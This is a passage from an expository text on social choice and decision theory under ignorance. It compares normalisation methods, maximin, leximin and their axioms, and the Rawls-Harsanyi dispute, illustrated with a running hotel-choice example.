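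| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the total of these scaled utilities and selects A. Relative egalitarianism applies leximin to them and selects D, the only option that is not the worst for any type. Maximin applied to the unscaled utilities selected B or C.

C dominates B, so nobody would have chosen B, but deleting it changes the council's choice from D to A, the option the third resident likes least. B was type 2's worst option. Without it, D becomes the worst, and its scaled utility under that type drops from 0.4 to 0. A, C and D then all have a lowest scaled utility of 0, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A, whose other two scaled utilities are both 1. This particular problem would disappear if the council could toss a coin between A and C. The toss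 has a lowest scaled utility of 0.5 with or without B, and no other lottery does better.

Relative utilitarianism still selects A when B is gone, but it has the same weakness. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option ranks first. Suppose E, a waste incinerator worth (−10, −10, 0), is added. The ranges of the three types grow from 6, 5 and 4 to 20, 19 and 5. Dividing by these larger ranges shrinks the first two types' differences over the other options much more than the third's, and C now beats A by about 2.6 to 2.2. Relative egalitarianism also selects C, having selected A from three options and D from four, although A, C and D were available every time.

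### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

This sensitivity to other options is the price of avoiding Arrow's theorem without any outside information about how the types compare. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept the price. They weaken Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on preferences between those two, chiefly by letting the intensity of preferences matter, and intensity shows only in comparison with other options. In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers give, the collective ranking of lotteries must satisfy the vNM conditions, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that also satisfies six axioms:

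- The ranking respects Pareto dominance.
- Swapping the labels of the types changes nothing.
- Giving one type's utilities a new zero or unit changes nothing.
- Redundant options do not matter. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others has the same utility under every type.
- Suppose a type is indifferent between everything, and the ranking puts p at least as high as q. If that type acquires preferences but remains indifferent between p and q, the ranking still puts p at least as high as q.
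- If one type's utility for one option changes gradually, the ranking does not jump at the limit, unless it becomes indifferent between everything there.

The fourth axiom replaces Arrow's condition. An option worth (7, 8, 3) would be redundant, because a coin toss between A and C has the same utilities, and adding the option to the table would leave every type's best and worst unchanged. B is not redundant, because the only lottery over A, C and D worth 4 under type 1 is C for certain, and C is worth 7 under type 2, whereas B is worth 4. The axiom therefore allows the ranking to change when B is deleted. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to reject relative utilitarianism, but can still accept this axiom.

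Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from simpler axioms about trade-offs. Under relative utilitarianism, moving one percentage point of probability from type 1's worst option to its best exactly offsets moving one point from type 2's best option to its worst, whatever the two types are.

*Relative Egalitarianism and Related Criteria* (Sprumont 2009) characterises relative egalitarianism axiomatically. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2021) groups this approach with that of Dhillon and Mertens, because both use limited forms of Arrow's condition that concern intermediate options. Relative egalitarianism also respects Pareto dominance, treats types symmetrically and ignores redundant options, but it violates the independence axiom. In the scaled table it ranks A above C. Mixing each of them half and half with A gives A and a coin toss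 between A and C, so independence requires ranking A above the toss, but relative egalitarianism ranks the toss above A.

### Fixing the range in advance

One repair is to set each type's 0 and 1 by everything it could conceivably face, not just the options on the current list. Deleting B or adding the incinerator would then change nothing. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection loses its force if preferences are fixed and every individual has a worst imaginable outcome that is always on the list, even if it is infeasible.

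One reason to want a fixed range is that any method of this statistical kind leads to cycles if we apply it separately to each list of options, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose one type ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. With only two options on the list, each type gives 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, so adding up the utilities amounts to counting votes. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two to one.

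Separate scaling also treats every decision as equally important to everyone. Luce and Raiffa's example, which Fleurbaey and Zuber repeat, is a gamble over a dollar between a rich person and a poor one. If each person's utility is scaled to the options on offer, the dollar counts as much for the rich person as for the poor one.

But a fixed range makes the choice depend on outcomes that are not on offer. Suppose everything that types 1 and 2 can imagine lies between 0 and 10 in the original units, but type 3 has a phobia, and its worst imaginable holiday is at −95. Its best is still C, at 5. On the new scale, type 3's utilities for A, B, C and D are 0.96, 0.99, 1 and 0.98, while type 1's are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. A now has both the highest minimum and the highest total. Type 3's preferences have almost no effect on the choice between the four hotels, although none of them involves the thing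 it fears. This would be right if the worst imaginable holiday were equally bad for every type, but the scaling assumes this without evidence.

The range may not exist. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if the outcomes are incomes and more is always better, there is no best outcome. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors add that on some moral theories the value of an option depends on what else is available, so one cannot give every conceivable option a fixed score. They still prefer a fixed scale to one that changes with the list of options, but admit that it would be much harder to use. A travel agent, for example, can see where a hotel stands among the four being considered, but has little idea where it stands among all possible holidays.

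Critics from Arrow onwards have also attacked the assumption that the best and worst options mean the same to different people. Under the scaling, someone who longs for Cardiff and someone who merely dislikes it least would both give it a 1. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, defenders of the scaling such as Isbell and Segal reply that they never made this assumption. They propose to treat everyone's best option as equivalent because that is fair, whatever people feel.

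That defence is reasonable for a council whose residents each have a claim to equal influence, but it is much less convincing for the travel agent. Only one client will go on the holiday, and the agent would like to know how much each mistake would matter to that client. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss a similar objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a moral theory. One could say the same about possible tastes that nobody turns out to have.

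### Equal variance

Scaling by the range uses only the highest and lowest utilities in each column. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Each theory is a utility type, weighted by her confidence in it. Her utilitarian outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all actions into permitted and forbidden, with little difference within each group. Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. If both theories are scaled to the same range, the lie falls as far below the best option under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony fall below ten billion happy lives under utilitarianism, so she should not lie even with 1% confidence in absolutism.

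One proposal is to give each type the same variance, the average squared distance of its utilities from their mean. Suppose there are a hundred options. One type gives fifty of them 0 and fifty 1. Another gives one option 0, one option 1 and the other ninety-eight 0.5. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.5 for the first type and about 0.07 for the second. Equalising the variances stretches the second type's scale about sevenfold relative to the first, so that it also has some influence over ordinary choices.

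Scaling utility functions to equal variance is meant to give each type "equal say", and there are two arguments that it does. The first is geometric. With n options, each utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the functions that give every option the same utility form a line. A type with such a function has no influence on the choice, so distance from this line can measure influence. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so types with equal variance are equally far from the line. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports scaling by the range.

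Their second argument is based on voting power. They start from complete uncertainty about how confidence will be divided among the types, and add a tiny amount of confidence to one of them. The types have equal say if this raises the expected value of the decision by the same amount whichever type receives it, measured by that type's own utility function. Only equal variance satisfies this condition. If we count only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, we get a different normalisation, which equalises the average difference between two random options. They tentatively favour variance, as the only method that both arguments can support.

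In the four-option table, equal variance makes little difference. The types' standard deviations are about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5, and A still has the highest total after we divide each type's utilities by its standard deviation. If we also set each type's mean to zero, maximin selects D, but equal variance does not require that step. Equal variance provides comparable units, which are enough to rank options by total because that ranking does not depend on where the zeros are. Maximin also requires an assumption about levels.

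Variance also depends on how we count options. Adding ten near-identical versions of B would change every type's variance but not its range. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors set the weights using the decision maker's prior probabilities of facing each set of options, so two advisers with different priors would scale the same types differently.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the project, is less optimistic and says the search for a principled normalisation has, in a certain sense, failed. It also notes that every normalisation that leads to efficient choices is vulnerable to lying, unless one type always decides. In the 0-1 table, for example, relative egalitarianism selects D. If the first resident pretends to like D no better than C, D's lowest scaled utility falls to 0, and the tie-break selects A, that resident's favourite. Lying is a concern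 for the council but not for the patient who is unsure of their own tastes.

### Money and the poverty line

Another approach is to measure every type's utility in something we can already compare, such as money. The travel agent could ask what each type of client would pay for each hotel. For a lottery, the amount would be its certainty equivalent. This gives the columns a common zero and a common unit, but it assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. If type 3 would pay £100 for each point of utility and the others £10, adding up the payments ranks the hotels as they were ranked when we multiplied type 3's utilities by ten, so C wins, perhaps only because type 3 is rich.

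Fleurbaey and Zuber also start from consumption as a common measure, but use it to scale vNM utilities rather than to replace them. Their main objection to 0-1 scaling is that it counts a risk-averse person as better off than a risk-neutral person with the same consumption, although one would normally think of risk aversion as a burden. Suppose Ruth's utility for x thousand pounds is √x, which makes her risk-averse, and Sam's is x. If x ranges from 0 to 100, their scaled utilities are √x/10 and x/100. At x = 25, Ruth's is 0.5 and Sam's is 0.25, and hers is higher at every level between the extremes.

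The ceiling also affects who should get more. Below 25, an extra pound raises Ruth's scaled utility more than Sam's, and above 25 it raises Sam's more. If the ceiling were 400, the switch would come at 100. So if both have 50, the next pound should go to Sam under the original ceiling but to Ruth under a ceiling of 400.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose making everyone's utility function equally steep at a poverty line. If the line is at 36, Ruth's utility becomes 12√x and Sam's remains x, so that an extra pound at the line adds the same utility for both. Whatever the ceiling, an extra pound adds more to Ruth's utility than to Sam's below the line, and less above it. When comparing populations whose members differ, they also set the utility levels equal at the line, so Ruth never counts as better off than Sam when both have the same amount.

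They assume that nobody likes risk and that both individuals and the planner maximise expected utility, then derive the scaling from two axioms. The first is Pareto dominance. The second is that, when there is no uncertainty, a transfer from someone above the line to someone below it does not make things worse, provided both stay on their own side. Suppose Ruth is just above the line and Sam just below. A small transfer from her to him can avoid lowering total utility only if his utility is at least as steep as hers. If their positions were swapped, hers would have to be at least as steep as his, so the two slopes must be equal at the line.

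The result limits inequality. The best division of a fixed amount leaves nobody below the line if there is enough for everyone to reach it, and nobody above the line if there is not. By contrast, the 0-1 total can give one person a share arbitrarily close to the whole, depending on people's preferences. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that a stronger principle, which approves of every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one without mentioning a line, conflicts with Pareto dominance as soon as two people differ in their attitudes to risk.

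Their method depends on a good common measure. The measure must agree with each person's own preferences over the goods it summarises, and moving some of it from a richer person to a poorer one must seem desirable. Income may satisfy both conditions fairly well when a council distributes grants. It is less helpful for deciding between a library and a pool, because the council would first have to work out how much money each building is worth to each resident.

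## Maximin and leximin, and the axioms behind them

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest utility across types is highest. In the four-option table, it permits both B (4, 4, 4) and C (4, 7, 5), although C dominates B, giving the same utility under the first type and more under the other two.

Maximin never permits an option when another is better under every type, since raising every entry in a row also raises the lowest one. But an improvement that leaves the lowest entry unchanged doesn't affect maximin's ranking. Maximin therefore respects strong dominance but not Pareto dominance.

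The chooser can easily work around this by dropping dominated options after applying maximin. If x dominates y, the lowest entry of x is at least as high as that of y, so if maximin permits y, it also permits x. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, make this property one of the nine axioms in their characterisation of maximin. When the list of options is finite, the property guarantees that maximin permits at least one efficient option.

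With infinitely many types, even strong dominance can fail. Suppose the types are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and under type n one option has utility 1/n and another has 2/n. The second option is better under every type, but the utilities of both get arbitrarily close to zero, so maximin treats the two as equal. Mosquera and colleagues accept consequences of this kind because they see maximin as a theory of cautious choice, where the aim is to avoid disasters rather than to find the best option. Still, it is hard to see why caution should make anyone indifferent between two options when one is better under every type.

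### Milnor's axioms, applied to types

In Maskin's restatement, Milnor's theorem says that maximin is the only criterion that satisfies six axioms. For utility types they are:

- Ordering. The choices come from a single ranking, so adding or deleting an option never changes how two others compare.
- Strong dominance. The criterion never permits an option when another is better under every type.
- Symmetry. Swapping the labels of the types changes nothing.
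- Deletion of repeated types. Listing the same type several times changes nothing.
- Continuity. If the utilities change gradually and the criterion permits an option at every stage, it also permits that option at the limit.
- Convexity. If the criterion permits two options, it also permits any available option whose utility is halfway between theirs under every type.

An example with two types shows how the proof works. The options (4, 8) and (8, 4) rank equal by symmetry. If we list the first type twice, they become (4, 4, 8) and (8, 8, 4), which must also rank equal. By symmetry again, (8, 8, 4) ranks equal to (4, 8, 8). So (4, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 8) rank equal, and so does everything between them, such as (4, 7, 8). The same steps work for any number of types, so only the lowest and highest entries in a row can matter.

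The rows (4, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 4) rank equal by symmetry. Halfway between them is (4, 6, 6), which convexity makes at least as good as either. Only the lowest and highest entries matter, so (4, 6, 6) ranks equal to (4, 4, 6). Repeating the step gives (4, 4, 5), then (4, 4, 4.5), and so on, each at least as good as (4, 4, 8). By continuity (4, 4, 4) is at least as good too, and it cannot be better, because none of its entries is higher. So any row whose lowest entry is 4 ranks equal to a row of 4s. Strong dominance puts a row of 4s above a row of 3s, which gives maximin.

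The first half of this argument does not use convexity. It gives a theorem of Arrow and Hurwicz, which Maskin also restates, that under ordering, symmetry, deletion of repeated types and a weak form of dominance, the ranking depends only on each option's best and worst case. With a thousand types, for example, an option worth 10 under 999 of them and 1 under the last ranks equal to an option worth 1 under 999 and 10 under the last. A council could hardly accept this, and a travel agent might, but only if they have no idea how common any of the types are.

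Convexity rules out optimistic criteria such as maximax, which judges each option by its highest entry. Mosquera and colleagues interpret convexity as not minding a coin toss between two options one has already accepted. Someone using maximax would mind, because they would accept (4, 8) and (8, 4) but not the toss between them, which is worth (6, 6). *Maximax, leximax, and the demanding criterion* (Naeve, 2000) replaces convexity with concavity, which represents a liking for risk, and characterises the optimistic counterparts of maximin and its refinements.

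If we drop convexity, and require instead that a shared constant and a shared positive multiplier for the whole table change nothing, a family of criteria remains. Each gives an option the score

α × highest utility + (1 − α) × lowest utility,

where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz characterised this rule in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he did so before Milnor's paper and took his axioms from a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff. In the four-option table, A scores 1 + 9α, B scores 4, C scores 4 + 3α and D scores 3 + 4α. C wins if α is above 0 but below 1/2, and A wins if α is above 1/2. At α = 0 the rule is maximin, and B ties with C again.

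### Repeated types

Of Milnor's axioms, deletion of repeated types separates maximin most sharply from adding up. Suppose we list type 3 three times. The totals for A, B, C and D change from 20, 12, 16 and 16 to 22, 20, 26 and 22, so the option with the highest average changes from A to C. The lowest entry in each row stays the same, so maximin still permits B and C.

A similar axiom is useful even when we know only how each type ranks the options. *A characterization of the maximin rule in the context of voting* uses a duplication condition and four other conditions to single out the rule that judges each option by its worst position in any voter's ranking. If we count a tie for last place as last, this rule selects D from the four-option table, because every other option is last for somebody.

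The economist Ken Binmore regards indifference to repeated states as indispensable under complete ignorance, and considers its violation fatal to equal weighting. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection would rule out every plausible criterion, and proves it with the same steps as above. Symmetry and deletion of repeated types together imply that (4, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 8) rank equally, but (4, 8, 8) Pareto-dominates (4, 4, 8). So no criterion can combine Pareto dominance, symmetry, deletion of repeated types and a consistent ranking.

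If we want Pareto dominance, we need to know when two columns are the same type. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states. The idea seems more natural for types, because a type is a utility function and two functions are the same if they agree everywhere. But it would probably create an enormous number of types too. "Likes the sea" and "likes the sea and owns a bicycle" may agree about the four hotels on offer, but they would count as different types if they disagreed about a hotel with a bicycle shed.

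### Leximin and two other refinements

Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. The table's rows, each sorted from lowest to highest, are A (1, 9, 10), B (4, 4, 4), C (4, 5, 7) and D (3, 6, 7). Leximin therefore ranks C first, then B, D and A. It always respects Pareto dominance, because raising any entry improves the sorted row.

However, listing a type twice can now change the ranking. Leximin ranks (8, 4) and (4, 8) equally, but if we list the second type twice, they become (8, 4, 4) and (4, 8, 8), and leximin prefers (4, 8, 8). This suits the council, but the travel agent's choice now depends on how finely they happened to divide their clients' tastes.

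Other refinements were designed to avoid this. Behringer's *On optimal decisions under complete ignorance* (1977) proposes a criterion that its subtitle describes as stronger than both Pareto and maximin. The simplest way to meet that description is to apply maximin and then discard dominated options, which leaves only C. Barberà and Jackson's *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (1988) studies a rule that builds Pareto dominance into each comparison. The rule compares two options by ignoring every type under which they have the same utility and applying maximin to the remaining types. For B and C, ignoring type 1 leaves (4, 4) for B and (7, 5) for C, so the rule ranks C higher.

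The protective criterion respects Pareto dominance and is unaffected by repeated types, so by Gustafsson's theorem it must violate some other condition. It violates transitivity. The options (8, 4, 4) and (4, 8, 8) tie, because they differ under every type and both have a lowest entry of 4. The options (4, 8, 8) and (8, 8, 4) also tie, because they are equal under type 2, and ignoring it leaves (4, 8) and (8, 4). Transitivity would then require (8, 4, 4) and (8, 8, 4) to tie, but (8, 8, 4) wins because they differ only under type 2, where it has the higher entry.

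The table below compares the criteria so far. All of them satisfy symmetry and, for finitely many types, strong dominance.

| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz (α strictly between 0 and 1) | Leximin | Protective criterion | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent ranking | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pareto dominance | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeated types do not matter | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
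| Indifferent types do not matter | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Convexity | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the order of the entries matters | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

### Axioms that use only the order of the entries

Maskin finds it a bit odd to assume that preferences obey axioms about probabilities in a theory that doesn't use probabilities. He therefore looks for axioms that make sense when the order of utilities is meaningful but the distances between them are not. This means we can compare utility levels across types, but not utility units.

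For maximin, he keeps the axioms of ordering, strong dominance, continuity, symmetry and deletion of repeated types. He replaces convexity with two axioms he calls ordinality and weak pessimism. Ordinality means that the choice stays the same under any change that preserves the order of all the entries in the table. Weak pessimism means that in at least one problem the chooser rejects an option with a higher best case than the one they pick.

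One cautious choice then commits the agent to complete caution. Suppose an agent picks B (4, 4, 4) when the only alternative is A (10, 9, 1). Ordinality lets us replace 4 with 1.1, 9 with 999,999 and 10 with a million, because the order of the entries stays the same. The agent must therefore also prefer a sure 1.1 to an option worth about a million under types 1 and 2 and 1 under type 3. Anyone who finds this absurd is relying on distances between utilities, since without them it means nothing to call a million "much" more than 1.1. This gives them a good reason to reject ordinality, but they then need to explain how they compare units between types.

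Maskin obtains leximin from a similar list. He keeps ordering, symmetry, ordinality and weak pessimism, and strengthens strong dominance to Pareto dominance. He replaces continuity and the deletion of repeated types with an axiom that types who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. The theorem requires infinitely many levels of outcome, unless one adds a weak version of the duplication axiom that applies only when no two options share a utility level anywhere in the table. He derives the main result from d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem about leximin.

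Maximin violates the axiom about indifferent types. Suppose the travel agent adds a fourth type, a client who values every hotel at 0. The lowest entry in every row is now 0, so maximin permits all four options. This client doesn't care which hotel the agent picks, yet adding this type removes the agent's reason for rejecting A. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest entries, so it still selects C.

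Maskin's derivation of equal weighting shares four axioms with his list for leximin (ordering, symmetry, Pareto dominance and the one about indifferent types) and adds continuity. Instead of ordinality and weak pessimism, it requires only that the ranking stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and the same constant is added to each. His formal statement of the theorem omits this requirement, but his proof relies on it. Without it, ranking options by the sum of the square roots of their utilities would satisfy the other axioms when utilities are positive.

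### Hammond's equity axiom

Leximin can also be derived using an axiom about conflicts between two types. Suppose two options differ only under two types, and one of these types is worse off than the other under both options. The equity axiom, named after the economist Peter Hammond, requires choosing the option that the worse-off type prefers. For example, it ranks (4.1, 4.2, 5) above C (4, 7, 5), although type 1 gains only 0.1 and type 2 loses 2.8. Bosmans and Ooghe describe the axiom as making every transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one acceptable, however much of it is lost along the way.

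Hammond proved that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies this axiom, symmetry and Pareto dominance. The axiom doesn't directly cover conflicts between one type and many others, but transitivity extends it to them. Suppose type 1 has utility 1 and a thousand other types have 1,000 each. Lowering one of the thousand to 2 and raising type 1 by a millionth is an improvement under the axiom. Repeating this for each of the others leaves type 1 with 1.001 and everyone else with 2. Every step was an improvement, so the whole change is too. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general result of this kind. If a criterion ranks any two options using only the utilities in those options, and follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent, it must always follow leximin.

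d'Aspremont and Gevers show how nearly the axiom follows from comparing levels alone. In a conflict between two types, one of whom is worse off either way, the order of the four utilities is always the same. If only that order counts, and indifferent types have no influence, the criterion has to settle all such conflicts in the same way, always for the worse-off type or always for the better-off type. Few people would want to favour the better-off type every time, which leaves Hammond's axiom. A compromise that weighs the size of the gain against the size of the loss is unavailable, because sizes require comparable units.

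Leximin can also follow from axioms with no explicit concern for equality. *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* derives maximin and leximin from symmetry, Pareto conditions and a principle about harm. Suppose a council ranks plan x above plan y, and one resident then becomes worse off under both plans while everyone else's utilities stay the same. Roughly, the principle forbids the council from switching to y if that resident still prefers x. Ranking plans by total utility violates this. If x gives two residents utilities of (5, 5) and y gives them (3, 6), x has the higher total. If the first resident's utilities then fall to 2 under x and 1.5 under y, the totals become 7 and 7.5, and the council switches to y, harming that resident further.

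Maximin satisfies only a weaker form of Hammond's axiom. If a third type is worse off than both of the types in conflict, the lowest entry does not change and maximin ranks the two options equally. Bosmans and Ooghe characterise maximin by combining a weak equity axiom with symmetry, continuity and strong dominance. *A characterization of the maximin social ordering* (Miyagishima, 2010) gives a similar result without a separate symmetry axiom.

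### Why leximin is discontinuous

Suppose the utility of C under type 1 approaches 4 through the sequence 3.9, 3.99, 3.999 and so on, while its other utilities stay at 7 and 5. Leximin ranks B (4, 4, 4) above C at every step, because B's lowest entry is higher. At the limit, C is (4, 7, 5). The lowest entries now tie, so leximin ranks C higher because its second-lowest entry is 5 and B's is 4. Leximin therefore permits B at every step but not at the limit, which violates continuity. Maximin also ranks B higher at every step, but it ranks the two equally at the limit, so it still permits B.

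No one can measure utilities exactly, so whether the travel agent books B or C under leximin may depend on rounding. If exact ties are rare, leximin will nearly always choose the same option as maximin. For example, both choose B over (3.999, 7, 5), because that option is a thousandth worse under the worst-off type. Leximin's respect for Pareto dominance helps only when an option is exactly as good as another under the worst-off type.

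A smoother rule can come close to leximin. For instance, we can score each option by adding up −1/uᵏ across the types, with k > 0. The larger k is, the more the score depends on low utilities. At k = 1 the ranking is C, D, B, A. By k = 4, B has overtaken D and the order matches leximin's. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits Hammond and two other writers with the formal link between leximin and extreme inequality aversion for rules that add up a score for each person. If the ranking need not be separable in this way, extreme aversion leads to a wider class of rankings that give priority to the worst off.

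### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute about maximin began with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing their society's basic institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Each person faces a table like the one above, with the positions they might occupy as columns. Rawls argues that they would judge each set of institutions by the position of the worst-off person, a rule he calls the difference principle, and use leximin where they need a more specific rule.

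Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the job. By the same reasoning, one could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks the basic fault is that maximin makes behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, however small its probability. Similarly, if only one of the travel agent's clients in a million were of type 3, maximin would still reject A because of that client.

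An obvious answer is that the chance of a plane crash is known to be small, whereas maximin is for people who have no probabilities. Rawls recommends it only under special conditions, such as when people have reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives intolerable. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but says this happens only when maximising expected utility would lead to options that are as good or almost as good. He has a point, because if someone cares little about gains above the minimum, a vNM utility function already reflects this, and the numbers in the row will be nearly equal above that point.

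In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls says that maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are two very different things, and that he will defend the first without relying on the second. The distinction matters for our table. When the columns are residents, Harsanyi's complaint about unlikely events does not apply, because the third resident certainly exists.

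Harsanyi gives separate examples against the equity criterion. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But this depends on what the utilities measure. If they measure only how each patient fares from now on, and dying now is equally bad for both, the lowest utility is the same whoever gets the drug. Leximin then depends on the survivor's utility, which is higher if the otherwise healthy patient gets the drug. Harsanyi's claim holds if the utilities measure whole lives and the cancer patient's life has been worse.

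His education example is harder to avoid. A society has some indivisible resources left over. It can use them to teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give a person with a severe intellectual disability some training that would bring trivial improvements, such as learning to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle favours the training, because the disabled person is worse off either way. It would favour the training even if many other people had to give up higher education to pay for it. This is a more realistic form of the thousand-step argument from Hammond's axiom.

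Rawls knew his principle had such implications and accepted them. He appealed to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves and never only as means. He thought we violate this principle if we override one person's interests because others would gain more. Harsanyi considers this a forced reading of Kant, since denying someone a resource they never owned does not use them for anything. He adds that if it did count as using them, denying the mathematician an education for the sake of a trivial benefit would be an even worse violation.

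Rawls's other reply was that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which people should not apply to a doctor's patients or a university's students. Harsanyi answers that his examples are easy to enlarge. For instance, a country must decide whether to spend its medical budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest, and its choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asks what number of people could mark the boundary between small-scale and large-scale morality. Rawls may have meant the kind of decision rather than the number of people, because his principles are for a society's basic institutions. But national budgets for health and education are close enough to basic institutions that this distinction does not fully answer Harsanyi's examples.

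*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, by Moehler (2018), argues that people often mistake the dispute for a technical disagreement about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls leaves probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi gives everyone an equal chance of being anyone to model impersonal concern for the total. If so, no theorem about choice under ignorance could settle the dispute, because the two disagree about whether the people behind the veil should have probabilities to use.

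Harsanyi does allow that maximin can be useful as an approximation. It requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities, which helps in, say, the study of taxes. If a study based on maximin finds that the top tax rate should be 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the right rate is no higher, and probably a little lower.

### How one extreme type can decide

Harsanyi's worst-off person is real, but the travel agent makes up the list of types, and adding one type can change which hotel maximin selects. Suppose the agent adds a fourth type who would dislike all four hotels, with utilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D. These are the lowest entries in each hotel's row, so maximin now selects D, even though no other type ranks D first. Leximin also selects D, because there are no ties to break. Even if the three original types preferred another hotel by a hundred points,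 D's lead of a tenth of a point under type 4 would still decide the choice.

Milnor's axioms do not strictly require this. Puppe and Schlag (2006) find that when states have different ranges of possible payoffs, the axioms still single out maximin if these ranges overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those bad states is also consistent with the axioms. Overlap matters because the proof above began by swapping (4, 8) and (8, 4), which requires that both types can have both utilities. If type 4's utility never rises above 1 and the others' never falls below it, no such swap is possible, and symmetry does not constrain how we weigh type 4 against the rest.

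So an agent who accepts all of Milnor's axioms may still leave out a type that is miserable whatever happens. But this depends on type 4 really being worse off everywhere, and choosing a different zero for its utilities would remove the problem. In the original table the ranges do overlap, with type 3's utilities running from 1 to 5 and type 1's from 4 to 10, and there it is harder to avoid the influence of one low entry.

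In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz define a condition called closure under union. If someone would choose the same action under each of two sets of possibilities, they must also choose it when the sets are combined. For choices between two actions with finitely many states, maximin can produce any pattern of choices that satisfies this condition, given some table of values.

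One of their own examples makes closure under union look less plausible than it first sounds. Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. He finds an unmarked bar, and would eat it if he knew it was either Swiss or French, and also if he knew it was either Swiss or American. Closure under union then requires him to eat it if it could be Swiss, French or American. We can go on adding countries whose chocolate he dislikes, and he must still eat the bar as long as it could be Swiss.

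Averaging violates closure under union. Suppose the agent chooses only between A and C. Type 3 prefers C by 4, type 2 prefers A by 2, and a new type prefers A by 3. C has the higher average when the list contains types 2 and 3, or type 3 and the new type, but A has the higher average when the list contains all three. Under maximin, an agent who thinks the client may be type 3 chooses C even if all ninety-nine other types on the list prefer A, provided C is worth more than 1 to each of them. Learning more about those ninety-nine doesn't change the choice, and the agent will switch to A only after ruling out type 3.

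## Worst-case evaluation of lotteries and the completion of the Pareto ranking

With the four hotels in the table, maximin guarantees the travel agent's client a utility of 4, from B or C. The agent can guarantee a higher expected utility by randomising. The lottery that beat B earlier, with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, gives expected utilities of (4.6, 7.2, 4.6). Its minimum of 4.6 is higher than the minimum for either A, which is 1, or C, which is 4.

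Mixing helps because A and C do badly under different types. Each percentage point of probability moved from C to A raises expected utility by 0.06 under type 1 and lowers it by 0.04 under type 3. Expected utility starts at 4 under type 1 and 5 under type 3, so the two are equal after ten points. Moving more than that would lower the guarantee.

### Least favourable weights

We can show without checking every lottery that no other one guarantees more than 4.6. With the weights 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which made D tie for first place earlier, A, C and D each average 4.6 and B averages 4, so no lottery over the four has a weighted average above 4.6. A lottery guarantees only the lowest of the values being averaged, which is never above their weighted average, so no lottery guarantees more than 4.6.

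We can also find these weights from the lottery. Type 2's expected utility is 7.2, which is above the minimum, so type 2 does not limit the guarantee and gets no weight. The other two weights must make A and C equally good, since otherwise a chooser who maximised the weighted average would use only one of them. If type 1 has weight w, A's average is 10w + (1 − w) and C's is 4w + 5(1 − w), which are equal when w = 0.4.

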